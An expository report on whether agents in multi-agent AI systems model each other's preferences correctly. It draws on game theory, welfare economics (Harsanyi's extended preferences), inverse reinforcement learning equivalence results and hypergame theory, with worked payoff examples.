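# Consistency of agents' models of one another's objectives in multi-agent AI systems

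## What it means to model another agent's preferences

An AI agent that shares an environment with other agents can usually do better if it has some idea of what they want. For example, a program that haggles over a price for its user has to guess how badly the other side wants the deal. An agent's representation of what another agent wants is its partner model, which may be wrong. Preference consistency requires only that the model rank the possible outcomes in the same order as the modelled agent does. Researchers have not settled on a name or a definition for this property. Much of the theory comes from game theory and social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one), which both developed through the study of people, firms and states.

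AI agents run into the problem when they negotiate for users. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) describes a calendar agent that must settle days and times with other agents. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger hypothetical case, in which agents for an aid organisation, two governments and a logistics company divide up airspace, routes and supplies after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the aid organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company is concerned with its costs and contracts. An automated car that is trying to merge faces the same problem, with only a few seconds to judge whether the car in the next lane would rather let it in or keep its place. The problem also arises in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several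 programs learn by trial and error in one environment. Each program learns to accumulate reward, a numerical signal set by its reward function, and the reward for an action depends on what the other programs' reward functions lead them to do.

Few current systems explicitly model other agents' preferences. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI*, coordination between today's agents tends to emerge from large-scale training or rules of thumb, with little analysis of incentives.

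### Preferences, utilities and games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an evaluation of one thing relative to another from an agent's point of view. The agent may strictly prefer X to Y or be indifferent between them, and "at least as good as" covers both cases. A preference ordering ranks all the outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed. Such a ranking requires the agent's comparisons to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it finds one at least as good as the other. They must also be transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

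A utility function represents the ranking by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers. In the simplest kind, an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent an agent's ranking of three bundles of goods exactly as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 do. Simon Fraser University's course notes include a theorem that a utility function can represent comparisons among a finite number of options if and only if they are complete and transitive (and each option counts as at least as good as itself). An agent that has to weigh uncertain outcomes against each other needs a cardinal utility function, in which the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

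Applying game theory to AI agents assumes that the modelled agent has a reasonably stable ranking of outcomes for its partner's model to match. What that ranking is depends on how preferences are defined. One tradition, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, defines utility as whatever an agent's choices consistently make more probable. On that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, game theory applies to a bee or a firm as readily as to a person. It presumably applies to software too. Economists now more often treat preferences as mental evaluations behind choices, a view that is harder to apply to a program. A designer might point to the reward function instead, but a trained agent's choices need not follow its reward function in every situation.

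A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a utility function for each over every combination of actions. The last part is what makes it a game: what a player gets depends on what everyone does. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest utility available against given actions of the others. An action is dominant if it beats the player's alternatives whatever the others do. The mathematician John Nash introduced the central solution concept, which now bears his name, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). A combination of actions $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if every player's action is a best response to the rest:

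$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i,$$

where $a_{-i}^*$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game called HiLo, in which Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each player gets 2 for up and left, 1 for down and right, and nothing otherwise. Up and left is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Down and right is also an equilibrium for the same reason, even though it is worse for both players.

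### Three meanings of "consistency"

"Consistency" has at least three meanings here, and agents' models can easily be consistent in one sense but not another. Some notation helps distinguish these meanings. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses $R_{ij}$ for agent $i$'s perception of agent $j$'s preference relation, so $R_{jj}$ is agent $j$'s own ranking. (A hypergame is a game described as each player perceives it.)

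In this report, preference consistency means that $R_{ij} = R_{jj}$, so agent $i$'s model of agent $j$'s preferences matches $j$'s actual preferences. A different condition, $R_{ij} = R_{kj}$, holds when agents $i$ and $k$ have the same model of $j$. If both models are correct, they must agree, but they may also agree because both observers made the same mistake. This second condition doesn't arise with only two agents, because each agent has a single observer.

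The remaining use of "consistency" concerns whether a single model contradicts itself. A model is inconsistent in this sense if, for example, it represents the partner as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026), which trains agents on comparisons between stretches of behaviour, uses "consistency" for a requirement of this kind, that the preference between two fixed sequences of states and actions must not depend on when they start.

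Making a model of another agent's preferences coherent can make it incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. A dealer who exploits her this way has an accurate model of her preferences, which includes the cycle, and removing the cycle to make the model coherent would make it wrong.

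Agents can understand each other's preferences without sharing them. Shared preferences would mean $R_{ii} = R_{jj}$, which doesn't involve either agent's model of the other. Two chess players, for example, want opposite results, and each knows what the other wants. Likewise, the agents in the earthquake case could understand one another completely and still disagree about who gets the first shipment.

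*Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) tested several of these conditions side by side in a bargaining game with 69 people. A proposer offers a responder a swap of coloured chips, which players use to move towards a goal square worth points. The responder can accept the swap, take a competing offer if there is one, or refuse everything. The researchers fitted statistical models to 536 proposals, varying the assumption about what proposers believed responders wanted. The score below is the average negative log likelihood, which rises when a model gives low probability to the offers people made, so lower is better.

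| Assumption about the proposers' beliefs | Score |
|---|---|
| No restriction: beliefs may be wrong and may differ | 4.07 |
| All proposers hold the same beliefs | 4.08 |
| Beliefs are correct | 4.09 |
| Proposers have no beliefs about the responder | 4.42 |
| Proposers think the responder wants what they want | 4.50 |
| Random choice | 5.01 |

The clear result, near the bottom of the table, is that proposers did not attribute their own preferences to the responder (a habit known as projection). A model that assumed they did fitted worse than one with no partner model. The other finding, that people's beliefs were slightly incorrect, is much less certain, because the gap between the top row and the "correct" row has a p-value of 0.07 and the two models behave almost identically on average. The fitted beliefs give it some support: responders fell into two types in a ratio of about 67 to 33,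 while one group of proposers behaved as if the split were roughly even and another as if 97 per cent were of one type.

### Knowing what an agent wants and predicting what it will do

A partner model is useful mainly for prediction. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that other agents' utilities matter to a decision-maker only as information about what those agents will do, and only in combination with beliefs about their rationality. To predict a partner's action from its preference ranking, the observer must therefore also know what the partner believes, including what it expects the observer to do, and how it chooses given those beliefs.

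The step can fail in HiLo. Suppose Ann and Bob each know both sets of payoffs exactly, and so have a perfect model of the other's preferences. Ann is sure that Bob will go right, so she plays down. Bob is sure that Ann will go up, so he plays left. Both respond sensibly to what they expect, but they get nothing. Two rational players will be in equilibrium if each has correct beliefs about the other's *choice*, whether or not they also know each other's payoffs.

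Inferring an agent's preferences from its actions is no easier. In earlier negotiation experiments, people often offered more than the other side needed to accept. Ficici and Pfeffer note that such a proposer may like being generous, or may wrongly believe that the responder would reject anything less (or may just dislike the risk of a refusal). The first explanation concerns the proposer's own preferences, and the second concerns its model of the responder. Their statistical model can separate these two in principle. When an offer is almost certain to be accepted, only the proposer's own preferences still affect how it values the offer. Once those preferences are known, the range of offers over which acceptance goes from unlikely to likely reveals the proposer's beliefs about the responder. The proof assumes that the proposer weighs offers as the model describes, and that someone could observe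 its behaviour over every possible offer.

### Two agents and one misordered pair

Suppose two agents can each cooperate or defect. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both cooperate, 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both defect, and 1 if it alone cooperates.

| Real payoffs | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each agent does best to cooperate if the other cooperates, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3, and to defect if the other defects, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

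Suppose, however, that each agent has its partner slightly wrong. It believes that the other values defecting alone at 4 and mutual cooperation at 3, and it has the other two values right. Agent 1 then takes itself to be in this game:

| The game as agent 1 perceives it | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

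In agent 1's model, agent 2 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if agent 1 cooperates, and 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating if agent 1 defects. Defection is dominant for agent 2 in this model, so agent 1 expects it to defect. Agent 1 would then get 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it defects. Agent 2 models agent 1 in the same way, so it defects too. Each gets 2 when both could have gotten 4, even though neither wants to exploit the other and neither made a mistake in its reasoning.

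The error behind this is small. Four outcomes make six pairs, and each agent's model of its partner has five of them in the right order. But the effect depends greatly on which pair is wrong. If each agent had instead swapped its partner's two lowest outcomes, the partner would have seemed to prefer cooperating alone to mutual defection. Cooperation would then have looked dominant for the partner, and both agents would have cooperated and received 4. Swapping the middle two would have left the partner's best responses correct. The share of pairs that a model gets right is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its errors will do.

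The example is also the reverse of HiLo, because each agent correctly predicted that the other would defect but was wrong about what the other wanted. Mutual defection is even a Nash equilibrium of the real game. An observer who checked only predictions would judge both partner models correct, and neither agent sees anything in the other's play that would reveal its mistake, which is one reason such mistakes can last. Projection would have helped here, since an agent that assumed its partner's payoffs mirrored its own would have had a correct model. Even a correct model only makes cooperation possible, because each agent must still think the other is likely enough to cooperate.

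In what the psychologist Scott Plous calls a Perceptual Dilemma, both sides most prefer mutual arms reductions and most fear disarming while the other arms, but each believes the other would most like to arm alone. Plous found this pattern in the nuclear arms race. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985) used survey data from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet elite. For *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what Soviet and American leaders preferred. These outside estimates are indirect evidence of what the leaders wanted, and even less direct evidence of what they believed about each other. Plous also accepts that for much of the Cold War the two powers' preferences did resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side is better off arming whatever the other does. In those years each side's belief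 about the other would have been accurate, and their weapons programmes would have looked much the same as in a Perceptual Dilemma.

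## Formal conditions for a correct model

A correct partner model must match the modelled agent's preferences, not only predict its actions. How closely it must match them depends on the choices it has to cover. If every action leads to a known outcome, the model only needs to rank the outcomes as the agent does, but gambles and tasks with many steps require more than a ranking.

### Imagining another agent's position

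The conditions for known outcomes come from welfare economics, where researchers wanted to compare different people's well-being. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) explains the construction behind these conditions with an example of two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each may also have preferences about being the other. Makena might, for example, rather be herself eating meat than be Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish. This is an extended preference, which ranks pairs $(x, j)$, meaning "being person $j$ in outcome $x$". The economist John Harsanyi developed the idea from the 1950s onwards.

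It matters whether an observer who imagines being in another person's position also takes on that person's tastes. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, contrasts Harsanyi with the economist William Vickrey on this point. Vickrey's observer imagines having someone else's income but judges it by the observer's own tastes, which in a partner model would be projection. Harsanyi's observer takes on the other person's tastes as well.

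Some philosophers doubt that extended preferences make sense, since Makena could not possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman reply that people have beliefs of the same kind. In a well-known example, the philosopher John Perry knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realise that it is him. He lacks a belief about which person he is, and an extended preference is likewise about which person to be. A software agent can avoid the puzzle because it can model its partner's ranking without representing itself as the partner.

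Harsanyi's principle of acceptance applies when an observer $i$ compares two outcomes from the position of one person $j$. If $j$ finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, then $i$, imagining being $j$, must do so too:

$$(x, j) \succeq_j (y, j) \;\Rightarrow\; (x, j) \succeq_i (y, j),$$

where $\succeq_i$ means "at least as good as" in $i$'s extended preferences. The identity axiom, which the economist Amartya Sen stated in 1970, makes the condition run both ways:

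$$(x, j) \succeq_i (y, j) \;\Leftrightarrow\; (x, j) \succeq_j (y, j).$$

Scholars often credit Harsanyi with the two-way version of the principle, and Mongin uses that version to reconstruct his argument. Greaves and Lederman point out that Harsanyi's own principle is only one-way, though they find no strong reason for either Harsanyi's choice or Mongin's.

Suppose $i$, imagining being $j$, is indifferent between all the outcomes. Every outcome is then at least as good as every other in $i$'s model, so the model satisfies the principle of acceptance whatever $j$ wants. It never reverses $j$'s preferences, but it contains no information about them. The identity axiom excludes this model because it requires $i$ to have a strict preference wherever $j$ has one. The identity axiom is therefore the condition that corresponds to preference consistency, $R_{ij} = R_{jj}$, where $R_{ij}$ is the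 ranking that $i$ arrives at by imagining being $j$.

That correspondence depends on reading an extended preference as a prediction, which is not what Harsanyi and Sen meant by it. Greaves and Lederman use an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement and wants to be an academic, while Neil values high earnings and wants to be a banker. Olga may know exactly what Neil wants but think so little of his values that, if she had to have them, she would rather be an academic and leave them unsatisfied. Her extended preferences then violate the identity axiom, even though her partner model of Neil is perfect.

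Harsanyi and Sen defended their conditions on ethical grounds. Harsanyi argued that a person's interests depend on their own preferences, not on what somebody else thinks is good for them. When researchers apply the axiom to agents that model each other, it becomes a test of whether the agents' models are accurate.

Neither condition specifies how the observer should form its ranking. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes two accounts of how people attribute mental states to others. In one, they reason from general laws of behaviour; in the other, they simulate the other person by adopting pretend beliefs and desires. A partner model formed in either way could satisfy the identity axiom. If the model is wrong, the observer has to change the model. The agents studied in *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and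 colleagues, 2023) instead revise their own preferences by combining them with their neighbours'.

### Gambles

A partner model can rank every outcome correctly and still predict an agent's choices badly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent assigns its best, middle and worst outcomes utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, while another agent's model of it assigns them 1, 0.1 and 0. The rankings are the same, so the model satisfies the identity axiom. Suppose the agent can then choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 under both sets of utilities. The agent turns it down because the middle outcome is worth 0.9 to it, but the model predicts that it will accept because the modeled utility of that outcome is only 0.1.

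The agent will give up the middle outcome only if its chance of getting the best one is above 90 per cent, but the model predicts that it will do so at any chance above 10 per cent. The model is therefore wrong about every gamble between those two figures. A negotiator using this model would expect the other side to reject a decent offer and hold out for a better one, and might concede much more than it had to.

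Gambles like this arise even when nothing in the environment is random, because an agent is usually uncertain about what others will do. In the earlier two-agent example, each agent got 4 if both cooperated, 3 if it alone defected, 2 if both defected and 1 if it alone cooperated. If an agent believes that its partner will cooperate with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $4p + (1-p)$ from cooperating and $3p + 2(1-p)$ from defecting, so cooperating is better if $p$ is above one half. Suppose a model of this agent ranks the payoffs correctly but sets the payoff for defecting alone at 3.9 instead of 3. The model predicts that the agent will cooperate only if $p$ is above about 0.91.

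To predict choices between gambles, the modelled utilities $\hat{u}$ must equal the true utilities $u$ up to a positive affine transformation:

$$\hat{u}(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

This is sufficient because multiplying every utility by $a$ and adding $b$ does the same to the expected utility of every gamble, which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. It is also necessary because two functions that rank all gambles the same way become identical once both are rescaled to give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any other outcome is then the probability $p$ at which the agent would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Functions that rank all gambles the same way must agree on this probability for every outcome. In the example, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and no rescaling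 can make them equal.

These conditions assume that the modelled agent chooses between gambles by expected utility, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require. Mongin accepts the axioms for the sake of argument but acknowledges well-known difficulties with them. If an agent violates the axioms, it may have no utility function of this kind for another agent's model to match.

### Tasks with many steps

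Many AI agents make long sequences of decisions, each of which affects what they can do next. The usual mathematical model of such a task has a set of states and a set of actions, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for each transition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the total reward it can expect:

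$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_0 + \gamma\rho_1 + \gamma^2\rho_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the reward at step $t$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A partner model in this setting is a second reward function, and a natural condition for its correctness is that the two functions rank all policies the same way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for a single agent with a fixed transition function and discount factor, this happens exactly when one reward function can be turned into the other by some combination of positive linear scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

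Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds the discounted difference between the new state's number and the old one's:

$$r_2(s, a, s') = r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a delivery robot has a discount factor of 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 0 at the depot and 10 at a bridge on the way to the customer. Potential shaping adds 9 to the reward for going from the depot to the bridge and subtracts 10 from the reward for going back. The return trip comes one step later, so its penalty is discounted to 9 and the round trip adds nothing. On every route, the shaping terms cancel in the same way except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot starts, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. The two reward functions therefore rank all policies alike, even though only the shaped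 one seems to make reaching the bridge an objective.

S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an agent can ask another for help, and the other agrees half the time. A reward of 4 for agreement and 0 for refusal has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for either answer. S'-redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

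In a task with only one state, a policy is a gamble over actions. Potential shaping can then only add a constant to every reward, and S'-redistribution has no effect, so the theorem reduces to the condition for gambles. In longer tasks, the policy-ranking condition requires the model to be right only about the gambles over sequences of events that the agent's policies can produce in its environment, not about every possible gamble.

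That creates a problem when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment includes the others. Suppose the agent that receives requests for help learns to agree nine times out of ten. Asking is then worth 3.6 under the reward function with 4 for agreement, but still 2 under the other. If the asker has an alternative worth 3 under both functions, it should ask under the first but not under the second. A partner model that was equivalent to the truth can therefore become wrong even though the agent it describes hasn't changed. Potential shaping and scaling don't have this problem, because the reasoning behind them holds for any transition function.

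A still weaker condition requires only that both reward functions have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate characterise this case too, and show that ranking all policies alike guarantees it but is not necessary for it. For example, utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for three options give the same best choice as utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0. A model that meets only this condition can predict an agent that is free to take its best option, but it may fail if another agent blocks that option, as often happens when agents compete or bargain.

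### Comparing one agent's gains with another's

Even a model that meets all these conditions does not determine which of two agents gains more from something. Dividing something between them often requires that comparison, though predicting each agent separately does not.

In the earthquake case, suppose the logistics agent can send a shipment to either a northern or a southern government. Each government assigns a utility of 1 to receiving it and 0 to going without. Doubling all of either government's utilities changes no predictions about that government's choices, including its choices between gambles, so the governments' preferences can't show which scale is right. But an agent that tries to maximise the sum of the utilities will send the shipment north if it has doubled the northern government's utilities and south if it has doubled the southern government's.

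Extended preferences were Harsanyi's solution. His impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, and ranks outcomes by the average utility:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j(x).$$

Mongin shows that this result needs an assumption that Harsanyi's own formal presentation leaves out, namely that all observers have the same extended preferences. The identity axiom does not provide it. The four alternatives open to Makena and Laurence form six pairs, and the axiom settles only two of them: being Makena with meat or with fish, and being Laurence with meat or with fish. Six different strict rankings of the four alternatives are consistent with it. Without uniformity, each observer $i$ ends up with its own average,

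$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{ij}(x),$$

in which $u_{ij}$ represents $j$'s preferences on a scale that depends on $i$.

Harsanyi argued that if psychological laws determine what people want, then observers who know those laws, and everything that has shaped a person, should all reach the same conclusion about how satisfied that person would be. Mongin grants the laws and the knowledge but denies that shared extended preferences follow. In his version of an old fable, a rich banker would prefer to be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, with the shoemaker's tastes, while the shoemaker would prefer to be rich and worried. Even if both understand both lives completely and agree on every prediction about what each man wants, they disagree about which man they would rather be. This disagreement is not a problem for partner models, which only have to agree on predictions.

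Greaves and Lederman argue that the problem goes deeper, because Harsanyi's programme also needs the principle of acceptance, or something close to it. Suppose $i$ and $j$ each prefer $x$ to $y$ for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be $i$ in $y$ than $j$ in $x$, and would rather be $j$ in $y$ than $i$ in $x$. A theory that respects people's preferences about their own lives, and also respects unanimous preferences, then has to rank these positions in a circle:

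$$(x, i) \succ (y, i) \succ (x, j) \succ (y, j) \succ (x, i).$$

The principle of acceptance would exclude this case, because $i$ ranks the outcomes for $j$ in the opposite order to $j$. But Olga's attitude to bankers suggests that well-informed, rational people can have such preferences.

A defender of Harsanyi could reply that Olga is not fully rational unless her preferences follow the facts about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman think this reply has a problem whether or not rational people can still disagree. If they can, any two people with opposite preferences between two lives make those lives impossible to compare. If even one person thought education was bad, no one could say that a life with more of it is better. If they can't, the theory is circular, because a life is better when rational people prefer it, and people are rational only when they prefer the better life.

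Several approaches preserve some interpersonal comparisons. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, replaces imagining oneself as another person with sympathy, an attitude of care and concern, and lets different observers have different extended preferences. Gandjour objects that this still gives only an order, with no measure of how much more one person gains than another. Mongin's reconstruction replaces the equal chance of being anyone with each observer's subjective probabilities. These probabilities determine the weight on each person's utility, but different observers may still use different weights.

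Greaves and Lederman see more promise in an approach that uses only each person's own ranking, so that someone's third-worst outcome, for example, counts as equal to anyone else's third-worst. A designer could easily build this rule into software agents, but it would be a convention about how to treat the agents and wouldn't measure how much they want things.

*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) allows some pairs of people to have no definite order of well-being. Zara is clearly better off than Juan if she and her family are safe and healthy while his family is in a concentration camp, but two people in similar circumstances may not be comparable. This approach seems the most usable for an agent that has to share out aid, since many such decisions need only crude comparisons. It would not help the agent divide aid between two governments whose needs are about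 equal.

### Measuring partial agreement

Real partner models will rarely be perfect, so researchers also need to measure how accurate they are. Kendall's rank correlation is a standard measure for rankings without ties. It takes the number of pairs of outcomes that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. In the two-agent example, each agent misordered one of its partner's six pairs, so the correlation is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

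Kendall's coefficient weights all pairs equally, so each of the three possible swaps of neighbouring outcomes in that example scores 0.67, even though the swaps have very different effects on play. The coefficient also ignores the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so the model that was wrong about the gambles scores a perfect 1.

When preferences depend on a few known features, researchers can compare weights instead. Suppose a buyer's utility is a weighted sum of an offer's scores on price and delivery speed. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the modelled weights are 1.2 and 0.8, the straight-line distance between them is about 0.72, even though doubling the weights changes none of the buyer's choices. Skalse and Abate make the same point about reward functions, and add that two functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. It therefore makes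 sense to put the weights on a common scale before comparing them, for instance by making them add to 1.

Comparing rescaled weights can still give a different result from comparing rankings. Suppose one offer scores 1 on price and 0 on speed, and another scores 0 on price and 1 on speed. A buyer with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 prefers the cheap offer, while a model with weights of 0.49 and 0.51 predicts the fast one. The two sets of weights are only about 0.03 apart, but they rank the offers in opposite orders. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are about 0.42 away from 0.6 and 0.4, but both sets favour the cheap offer. Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. The reversal in the first example matters for predicting the buyer's choice, but someone choosing on the buyer's behalf would lower the buyer's weighted score by only 0.02 by getting the order wrong.

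For sequential tasks, Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC metrics. Computing one involves removing the differences that potential shaping and S'-redistribution can produce, rescaling what is left to a standard size, and then measuring the distance. The default version ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike, and 1 for a reward function and its exact opposite (unless all policies are equally good). In a one-state task with three actions, the distance between the utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) is about 0.42, so this measure detects the error that Kendall's coefficient misses.

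STARC distances also limit how much harm a wrong model can do. Suppose someone uses the modelled reward function $r_2$ to replace a policy $\pi_1$ with a policy $\pi_2$ that looks at least as good. If $J_1$ measures value by the true reward function $r_1$, the loss satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(r_1, r_2),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant that does not depend on the reward functions. There is a matching lower bound on the worst possible loss, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient for keeping that loss small.

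The guarantee protects an agent when someone else chooses on its behalf, but it doesn't cover what agents lose by misjudging how others will respond to them. Suppose that in the two-agent example defecting alone were worth 3.99 to each agent, but each modelled the other as valuing it at 4.01. Each would then think defection was the other's dominant strategy, so both would defect and get 2. An error of 0.02 would have ruled out mutual cooperation, which is worth 4 to each agent, although even with correct models each would cooperate only if it were about 99 per cent sure that the other would too.

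## Games in which the players misread each other

In a standard game, all the players know the payoffs. Peter Bennett dropped this assumption in 1977 when he introduced hypergames, in which each player acts on its own version of the game. In the notation of Trencsenyi and colleagues, a hypergame consists of a set of players $N$ and a perceived game $G_i$ for each of them:

$$H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N}), \qquad G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i).$$

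Here $N_i$ contains the players that $i$ believes are taking part, $A_i$ the actions it believes they have, and $R_i$ the preferences it attributes to them. $R_i$ includes a ranking $R_{ij}$ for every player $j$, so preference consistency for the whole group requires $R_{ij} = R_{jj}$ for every $i$ and $j$. Hypergame analysis normally uses only the order in which players rank the outcomes.

A player can also be wrong about who is taking part or what they can do. In 1940 the French High Command prepared for a German attack on the Maginot Line or in the north, and didn't consider the Ardennes, where the attack came. Most of the results below concern hypergames in which players are wrong only about each other's payoffs. The base game of such a hypergame is the same game with everyone's real payoffs.

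### Beliefs about other players' beliefs

In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games, but each assumes that everyone is playing the game it sees. The earlier two-agent example is a first-level hypergame because each agent misreads the other and assumes that the other understands it.

In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that others may perceive the game differently. Player $i$ then has a model $G_{ij}$ of the game that $j$ perceives, which includes $R_{ijk}$, $i$'s view of $j$'s view of $k$'s preferences. Accuracy then also requires $R_{ijk} = R_{jk}$, which $i$ can satisfy even if $j$ is badly wrong about $k$'s preferences. Suppose agent 1 learns agent 2's true preferences and also learns that agent 2 misreads agent 1's. Agent 1's model is now accurate, but agent 1 will still defect because it expects agent 2 to defect. Correcting one agent's model doesn't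 help here unless that agent can also change the other's model.

A third-level hypergame adds what $i$ believes that $j$ believes about $k$'s perceived game. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) shows how quickly these layers build up in an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium enrichment equipment while feeding false data to its control system. An attacker who deceives an unsuspecting controller is playing a second-level hypergame. The level rises if the controller expects false data and tries to correct for it, and rises again if the attacker allows for that correction.

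Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level, partly because people seldom reason further and partly to keep the computation manageable. The earthquake case has four agents, which gives 4 perceived games at the first level, 16 at the second and 64 at the third.

### When play does not expose an error

Researchers use two similarly named equilibrium concepts for hypergames. The looser one, which Sasaki and Kijima call a hyper Nash equilibrium in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, only requires each player's action to belong to some Nash equilibrium of the game that player perceives. It describes what might happen in a single round, but the players may surprise each other.

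In the stricter concept, the whole combination of actions $a^*$ must be a Nash equilibrium of every player's perceived game:

$$a^* \in NE(G_i) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

Sasaki and Kijima call this a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. Trencsenyi and colleagues call it the hypergame Nash equilibrium, and in second- and third-level hypergames they require $a^*$ to be an equilibrium of every game that one player attributes to another. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) calls the looser concept weak and the stricter one strong.

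In the two-agent example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game as each agent perceives it. It is therefore stable, and the agents can stay mistaken about each other's objectives no matter how many times they play.

Sasaki and Kijima prove that if players are wrong only about each other's payoffs, every stable outcome is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game. This is because each player knows its own payoffs and, in a stable outcome, responds as well as it can to what the others actually do, so the outcome meets Nash's condition. Such errors therefore can't keep players at an outcome that would be unstable if they understood each other, but they can keep them at the worse of two equilibria.

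Sasaki and Kijima illustrate this with a game that has the same real payoffs as the two-agent example but different errors. Agent 1's model of agent 2 has three of the six pairs of outcomes in the wrong order, which makes defection look dominant for agent 2. Agent 2's model of agent 1 has four pairs wrong, but it still gives agent 1's correct best response to each of agent 2's actions. Agent 1 defects, while agent 2 thinks that either mutual cooperation or mutual defection is possible. If agent 2 defects, both agents see what they expected and remain at mutual defection. Agent 2, despite its less accurate model, might break this deadlock by cooperating, which would surprise both agents because agent 1 expected defection and agent 2 expected cooperation.

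In a second example, a couple is planning a date. He prefers boxing and she prefers a concert, but both would rather be together than apart. Suppose he thinks she has no interest in boxing and she thinks he has no interest in music. Each gives way, so he goes to the concert and she goes to the boxing. Neither expected this, so both have a reason to rethink their view of the other.

Suppose instead that he believes she is happiest sharing his hobby, while she still thinks he has no interest in music. They both go to the boxing, as they both expected. Sasaki and Kijima conclude that they will do so on every later date if, in addition, neither receives information without looking for it and both accept the outcome without frustration. That could change if a friend told him what she really likes, or if he noticed that she isn't enjoying herself and asked her why.

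For software agents, a signal of the partner's payoff, such as a shared record of rewards, would serve the same purpose as her expression. Agents that see only each other's moves have no such signal. But exposing the error isn't always an improvement, because the couple may be happy as they are and would have to argue about where to go if they understood each other.

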